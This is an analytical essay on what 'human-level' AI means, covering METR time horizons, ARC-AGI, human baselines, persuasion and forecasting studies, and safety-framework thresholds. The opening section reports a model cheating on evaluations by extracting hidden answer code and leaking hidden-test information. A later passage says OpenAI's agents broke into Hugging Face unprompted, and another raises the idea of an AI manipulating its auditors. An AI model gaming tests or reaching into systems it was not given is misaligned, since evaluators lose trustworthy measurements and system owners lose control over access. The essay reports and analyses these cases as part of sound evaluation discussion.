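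### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) also tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it put code into its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. Its horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

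| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR thought the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models.

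All three figures come from the same runs. A company that wants working code has good reason to count a stolen answer as a failure, though the model might have solved the problem if it had been unable to steal the answer. Someone worried about AI systems gaining unauthorized access can count the theft as evidence of a capability. Knowing how long people take to do a task doesn't determine which of these the test should measure.

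### Puzzles that people find easy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that many tests of AI measure skill at a task, which is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can obtain it by supplying enough training data or by building in the solution. Deep Blue, for example, played chess using a specially designed scoring function and enormous speed. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from old ones.

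To apply this definition, a tester needs to know what knowledge every test-taker starts with. Chollet proposed relying on knowledge that people have from birth or pick up very early. This includes basic ideas about number and shape, and the understanding that objects hold together and that some things act for a purpose. A test that relied only on this knowledge would give no advantage to someone who had read more books. Since no system can learn everything efficiently, Chollet also had to choose which tasks count. He chose the tasks that people can learn, because human intelligence is the only broad intelligence we know well enough to use as a reference.

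His original test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. The test-taker sees a few examples, each showing a grid before and after some change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, for example. Every square of the answer has to be right. Since each puzzle has its own rule, memorizing old puzzles shouldn't help much.

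This makes the test good at finding things that people learn easily and machines don't. The same design leaves it open to Yampolskiy's complaint that intelligence tests contain only things people can do. Chollet could reply that we shouldn't overlook a machine's failures at simple tasks just because it can do things people can't.

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, are interactive games without instructions. A player must work out what each action does and what the goal is, and the test takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% and describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores can hardly improve further. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level than the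 people who solved them.

Astra achieved that headline score with a "Provider Adapter" harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, for example by describing the game, carrying out the model's moves and controlling how much of the earlier play the model receives. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models.

The difference of 37 percentage points means that the test measures a model together with its harness. The higher score may be more useful for judging OpenAI's whole system, but comparing models requires a harness that all of them can use. On Chollet's definition, it also matters how much of the improvement came from the engineers. They would deserve much of the credit if they had written strategies for the games into the harness. If they had only helped the model keep track of what it had seen, the comparison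 with people would arguably be fairer, since people take the test with their own memories.

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called it a "meaningful step change", but the foundation said that saturating the benchmark doesn't prove AGI. The games are closed worlds in which the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, while most jobs are less predictable.

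### Which people took the test?

Human scores on the original ARC puzzles depend on how researchers combine people's answers. Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University (2024) gave the puzzles to 1,729 people, who solved an average of 64% on the harder of the two public sets. For 790 of the 800 puzzles in the two sets together, at least one person found the solution. Both results are human baselines, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on a test. A model that scored 75% on the harder set would beat the average participant by 11 percentage points but fall well short of a group that gets credit for every puzzle any member solves.

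Reports of human baselines often leave out what readers need to judge them. Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 of these baselines in evaluations of AI models, found common shortcomings and published a checklist for reporting baselines. Readers need to know how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them and whether they had the same instructions and tools as the model. Without these details, "better than humans" could mean better than specialists with a day to work and internet access, or better than tired people earning a few cents per question.

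Some tests have an answer key but no human baseline. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, asked 117 people to answer questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, social situations and moral judgment. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions but 45% on a test of whether remarks were supportive, below the 50% expected from guessing.

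One of these remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art". The answer key marks it as unsupportive. Participants gave it an average rating of 69 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means definitely supportive, and their confidence varied. A model that firmly answered "unsupportive" would get full marks, although most participants leaned the other way.

Ying and colleagues used only 30 questions from each benchmark, and some of the disagreement may have come from careless participants. But carelessness alone would more likely bring agreement down to 50% than below it. To test whether models are human-like, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing them with the whole range of human answers. They don't recommend this for theorem proving, where copying human errors would defeat the purpose.

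### Matching people by a different method

Even a careful baseline can't show how the model got its answers. Claas Beger, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles like Chollet's but simpler, each built around a basic idea such as "inside" or "above". The models had to solve each puzzle and state the rule they had found. The researchers judged whether each rule used the idea the puzzle was meant to test, and compared the results with rules people had written.

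When given the grids as text, the best models were about as accurate as people. But their rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did, and on the intended idea less often. For instance, if every example keeps only the tallest shape, and that shape is always the leftmost, the rule "keep the leftmost shape" gives the same answers. Someone checking only the finished grids couldn't tell which rule a model had used.

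When the models received the grids as pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, but they still often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it correctly. Accuracy alone would therefore overstate the models' capacity for abstraction with text and understate it with pictures.

A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, and people are also sometimes wrong about how they solved a problem. The study tested models from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Its method is still useful because two rules can give the same answer on one puzzle and different answers on the next. Moving the tallest shape to the right would show which rule a model follows.

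### Names that promise too much

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", which he called "wishful mnemonics". He advised them to use a name like "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the code understood something. Mitchell (2021) pointed out in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that researchers were naming their tests in the same hopeful way.

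Mitchell's examples included the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. By 2021 the best models had beaten the human scores on these tests. Those scores typically came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. According to one headline, computers were "getting better than humans at reading". Mitchell replied that the tests covered only very limited versions of these abilities, and that models could often do well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

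In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao tested the language model BERT on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, which involves choosing which of two statements supports an argument. BERT scored 77%, only three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that words such as "not" were clues to many of the answers. When they rewrote the test so that these clues no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance, because it had learned to use the clues without learning to follow the arguments.

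Mitchell was describing the models of 2021 when she judged that machines were far from matching people's general language abilities. Today's models can do much that those couldn't, but her warning about names still applies. "Time horizon" sounds like how long a model can be left alone, and a test of "reasoning" may require only one kind of reasoning. It helps to look at several of a test's questions before accepting a claim based on its name.

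### Human-level at which tasks?

Even when a test has a fair baseline and an accurate name, we can't tell from a model's score how it will do on other work. How hard a task seems to us is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, because we hardly notice the skills we use all the time. Mitchell cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that it is easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Google DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, but Gary Marcus replied that charades would be much harder for a machine.

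The same unevenness appears within a single profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents complete internal research tasks without help. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Suppose an agent counts as "human-level" if it can do at least half of a researcher's tasks alone. The same agent passes with about 55% if half of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are split equally between launching runs and writing code, but fails with 41% if half are writing code and the rest are split equally between the other two.

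These jobs also seem much harder for AI than METR's tasks of the same length. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, far shorter than the horizon of a working week reported for METR's newer tasks.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues from this sort of evidence that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that the 80% horizon is about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for unclear or impossible requests. He finds that the best models' estimated score on METR's scale is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

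Part of this gap may come from how people's times are measured. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, whereas METR times people who are new to the projects they work on. Naam mentions estimates that an expert could be up to ten times faster, but even a tenfold difference would leave a threefold gap at OpenAI. His METR-style figure is also an extrapolation from general capability scores, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

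The tasks probably explain much of the rest. METR's main tasks have clear instructions, and software can check the results. Developers can train models most easily on this kind of work, because they can use the same sort of check to decide which attempts to reward. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

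In the November update, METR also gave models tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, it asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Another organization might have different standards for a useful evaluation, but a manager there who saw only the time horizons might expect a model to save her a week of design work and still have to do that work herself.

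## Does anything change for risk when AI reaches human level?

Water freezes at 0°C because of how its molecules behave. The human score is a fact about people, so an AI system need not change in any comparable way when it passes that score. Some writers on AI risk therefore treat human level as an arbitrary point that machines will pass as they improve. Others think it matters a great deal, because people now do the work, hold the power and check what machines do.

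### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both argue that we overestimate how much human intelligence varies. Because we usually compare people with one another, a village idiot and Albert Einstein seem to be at opposite ends of the scale. On a scale of all possible minds, they argue, the two would be almost at the same point, with mice and chimpanzees far below and much room above. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gives the reasoning. By measures such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution required, the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the immense gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee.

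Bostrom compared brains with computer hardware to argue that intelligence can exceed the human level. A neuron can fire about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor goes through about two billion cycles. But a single cycle accomplishes very little, so these figures don't imply that a machine could think ten million times faster than we do. Aaronson's point that our brains had to fit through the birth canal is a better reason to expect that intelligence can exceed ours.

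If this picture is right, a machine that reached the village idiot's level would soon pass Einstein's. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the width of the human range affects how long we would have between AI capable enough to change the economy and AI capable enough to threaten our survival. A long interval would let developers find faults in weaker systems and correct them before building stronger ones.

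Pinker would object to putting all these minds on one line, but we can ask the same question about one task at a time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked up how long machines took to cross the human range at several tasks:

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
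| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner to superhuman | About 21 years |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Untrained person to trained person | About 3 years |

The chess and Go figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Korzekwa (2020) compiled the StarCraft dates, and the ImageNet figure comes from an AI Impacts summary (2020).

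Chess ratings give some idea of how wide the human range is, running from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest any person has reached. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2, a player who is d points behind should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game. A beginner playing someone rated 2,082 points higher should therefore score about one point in 160,000 games.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that the human range is substantial compared with the range below it. This contradicts Yudkowsky's claim that people are crowded together on the scale of intelligence, but not his claim that there is plenty of room above them, which AI Impacts doesn't address.

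Human brains are so similar that their large differences in performance are still puzzling. Slate Star Codex reports an explanation from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, based on harmful mutations. People share a design but have different small genetic faults, much as two engines of the same design can perform very differently if one has worn parts. Engineers who improve a chess program are still developing its design, not repairing faults in a finished one, so we can infer little from the similarity of human brains about how much work remains.

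The times in the table are also for whole fields of research, and a single system can cross the range much faster. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started by playing Go at random, and after three days of training it won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Decades of gradual progress in the field had made this possible, but gradual progress in a field doesn't guarantee that each new system will be only a little stronger than the last.

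### Harm from systems that can do very little

Yampolskiy's point that a machine doesn't have to be general to be dangerous applies even to very simple programs. In June 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, and the White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya could do little more than copy itself and scramble the contents of disks. People wrote and released it, though, so it isn't evidence about machines that choose their own targets.

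An overall rating can also hide a dangerous combination of abilities, especially if AI stays as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect. A system might find weaknesses in a bank's software faster than any person, yet be worse than a trainee at judging whether it had permission to exploit them. Averaging the two abilities could put it below human level, even though it would be more dangerous than a system that was mediocre at both.

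### When AI does the research

Reaching human level could matter most in AI research. A company with 1,000 good researchers can't easily hire 100,000 more, but it can run as many copies of a program as it has computers for. If the program did research as well as the staff, the copies could help build a better program, which could speed up the work further.

How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the project goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. The speed doubles if AI does half the work, and the project goes five times as fast if AI does 80%. The last few tasks make the biggest difference, because going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed. This is a good reason to care whether AI can match people at every part of research, and not only at most of it.

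In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It had already said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing the work.

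Both companies measured their own progress, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The gains are also smaller than the figures suggest. Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and without supervision, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast under the formula. Writing 80% of the code doesn't make research five times faster, because researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results. By OpenAI's own count, its agents were still completing fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering well but produced poor papers.

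There is no sign yet that this has led to a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The best score on Epoch's index rose by 17 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the rate of about 15 points a year that Epoch had measured since April 2024. Progress did nearly double in speed around April 2024, but agents could do very little research then. The index might miss a recent acceleration because it covers released models, and improvements can take months to reach them.

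### People who can refuse to work

Someone deciding whether to replace an employee with a machine compares it with the person she could hire for the money, rather than asking whether it is human-level in general. She may choose a machine that translates worse than a person but costs almost nothing. But a machine can also outperform people at the main part of a job without replacing them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) take an example from the sociologist Karen Levy. Besides driving, truck drivers inspect their vehicles, keep food cold, guard the cargo, and deal with customers and paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling machines what to do and supervising them.

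People also have power over anyone who needs their work. In March 1920, soldiers seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of a new German government. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, a general strike cut off the city's water, gas and electricity, and Kapp gave up after four days. With machines that could run the ministries and the waterworks, he could have ignored the strike.

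For this danger, the threshold is human level at the jobs a government can't do without. As in research, the last few jobs to be automated matter most, since the electricians alone might have been enough to stop Kapp. People also have to install machines in these jobs before the machines can take them over, which gives everyone else some time to object.

### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

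People now check much of what AI produces, and this gets harder once AI surpasses the checker's knowledge. Checking is still possible in some cases. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding them took a supercomputer. The proof assistant Lean can check mathematical proofs, although someone still has to make sure that the statement in the code is the one people wanted to prove. There is no equivalent tool for checking a company's business plan.

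Checking can also fail well before AI exceeds human knowledge, because there is too much to check. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed political questions by text with a partner who was trying to change their minds. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and an AI partner made about 37 factual claims in it. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about three hours.

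The participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had "lied or made things up." Inaccurate claims were as closely associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones. A professional auditor with more time would presumably do better than these paid volunteers in an online study, but an organization that runs thousands of agents can't give each one an auditor.

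Narayanan and Kapoor agree that having a person approve every action is a poor safeguard. Either the person ends up approving everything, or a competitor with a faster, less safe system wins. They recommend methods from other kinds of engineering, such as regular audits, strict limits on what a system can access, automatic cut-offs, and simpler, more reliable AI systems that monitor the more capable ones. None of these requires the supervisor to be as intelligent as the machine.

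People still have to set the limits and decide whether to believe the monitoring systems' reports. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that an AI system with the wrong objectives could manipulate the people auditing it through persuasion. Whether that is a serious worry depends partly on how much more persuasive than people a machine can be.

### Is human performance close to the limit?

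Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can't do much better than people at many tasks. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. Machines beat us easily at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but they think speed doesn't matter in most areas. In some areas, much of the outcome depends on chance. If a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election, the best possible forecast is 60%, and even that forecast leaves some error. They call this unavoidable error "irreducible" and think skilled people already make little more error than this.

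On this basis, they predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, describes such predictions as already falsified or soon to be, but the results from 2026 are less clear-cut.

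#### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

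| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a chat about a neutral topic (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap, but none of the individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words at once with hardly any delay, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited its messages to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

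In the last experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Afterwards, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

None of this directly tests the prediction about persuasion, because people lose nothing by changing an answer on a scale, and many would give a pound to charity anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test for this reason, although people in it gave up a £20 bonus. A fair test would measure whether AI could persuade people to hand over their savings more often than an experienced fraudster can, but an ethics board would be unlikely to approve it.

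The results are stronger evidence against the reasoning behind the prediction. The AI shifted opinions 50% more than world-class debaters did, which would have been impossible if skilled people were close to the limit of persuasion. Its lead also came from speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought was irrelevant in most areas. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so a trusted friend or a good speaker might do better than the debaters did.

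#### Ten professionals and ten bots

The forecasting evidence is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a seasonal forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

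This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it sounds, because the cup only loosely matches what was predicted. The people who enter aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and they compete as individuals. The questions range from oil prices to a hantavirus outbreak, and all resolve within four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

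Metaculus also runs a contest between a team of professional forecasters and a team of bots. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals chosen for their record, and separately combines those of the ten bots that did best on other questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, if an event happens, the bots' score for that question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave the event and h is the probability the professionals gave it. A negative score means the professionals did better.

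In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20 per question, the score they would get for giving a 49% chance to something that happened when the professionals gave it 60%. The average had risen to −1.25 by the spring of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a further rise to −0.26, which is like giving 59.8% instead of 60%. A gap that small could easily be due to luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

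This is the best available test of the claim about teams of trained people, and the prediction has held so far, since the bots have matched the human team but not beaten it. The tie may mean that both teams have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or that the bots are still improving and have only just caught up. The contest also covers many subjects besides geopolitics. And many forecasters now use AI for their own research, so it isn't purely a match between people and machines.

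ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical method to account for the time since then. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that the systems were compared with people who had stopped taking part two years earlier. For some questions, the systems also receive the current price from a prediction market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no system reliably beat that price once he accounted for the number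 of systems tested.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander doubts that forecasting is already close to its limit, even though prediction markets in one study beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on films. He points out that these percentages refer to root-mean-squared error, which can make big differences in knowledge look small. Suppose that in every match one team has a 60% chance of winning. Someone who always says 50% has an error of 0.5. Someone who correctly gives the stronger team 60% has an error of 0.49, which is only 2% lower, but could make a good living betting against the first forecaster.

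Alexander puts the odds at about 70–30 in favour of his view. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that he is too quick to extrapolate from the bots' recent progress. But it also argues that he gives Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit if forecasting does turn out to have such a limit. The second point seems right, because chance in elections doesn't limit what a machine can do in chemistry or computer security.

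AI also still seems to be weaker at some of the questions that matter most to people in power, such as what will happen if a minister adopts a policy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts think AI is still worse than the best superforecasters at these conditional questions, though nobody has yet measured this well.

Even if AI only ever matched human superforecasters, it would change who can use good forecasts. A team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI company called FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Similarly, a campaign that could afford a hundred canvassers can use a chatbot to hold as many persuasive conversations as people are willing to have. AI that only matches a skilled person can therefore have a much larger effect than that person could.

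### Where frameworks and laws draw the line

AI developers and governments have had to decide which level of capability calls for extra precautions. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both in their 2025 versions, set thresholds for the companies' own models. The European Union's AI Act and a California law passed in 2025 place legal duties on developers of the most powerful ones. Their thresholds are of four kinds:

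| Stated by | Example | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Google DeepMind: a model can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at a similar cost | A model with one dangerous skill that can't do the whole job |
| Help to an attacker | OpenAI: a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical weapons | Harm that no attacker intended |
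| Damage | California: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Harm spread over many small incidents |
| Computing power | European Union: developers used more than 10^25 calculations to train the model | Small, efficient models, and improvements after training |

Comparing AI with people makes sense for automated research, because the danger begins when people are no longer the bottleneck. But developers have to specify which people they mean. OpenAI's lower threshold for self-improvement is a model that helps its researchers as much as if each had a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this problem by comparing AI progress with earlier rates of AI progress. One of its thresholds was as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the 2018 to 2024 average rate. This approach would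 detect a dangerous acceleration whatever its cause, but only once it was under way or clearly coming.

A threshold based on how much a model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could do without it. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. If it instead compared each model with the one before, every step might look small, and a long series of small steps could let a novice build a weapon without any model crossing the threshold. The threshold also assumes that someone wants to do harm, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

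People want to prevent damage, but nobody can measure it in advance, so the California law has to refer to a "foreseeable and material risk" of it. There is also no agreement on how much damage is too much. OpenAI uses "severe harm" only for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

The California law offers a way to avoid Searle's question about whether machines have motives. Among other incidents, it covers conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". A court would only have to decide whether a person who did the same thing would be a thief, not whether the machine wanted to steal. The test may still be awkward for murder, which differs from an accident mostly in what the person intended.

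Computing power is the easiest of the four to check, and developers know it before they release a model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each word or piece of a word in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion words or pieces of words therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the European threshold. Doubling the number of parameters would put it above. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. But if better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train now could be matched with about 10^25 in two years. A better harness can also raise a model's abilities without more training.

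Some dangers could fall below all four thresholds. For example, a campaign could use a small, cheap model to hold a million private conversations with voters in the week before an election, with little regard for whether its claims are true. The model couldn't replace a team of researchers or help anyone build a weapon, its training would have taken fewer than 10^25 calculations, and its use would cause no deaths or property damage. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025, leaving it to other company policies, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Neither company's framework applies to models built by others.
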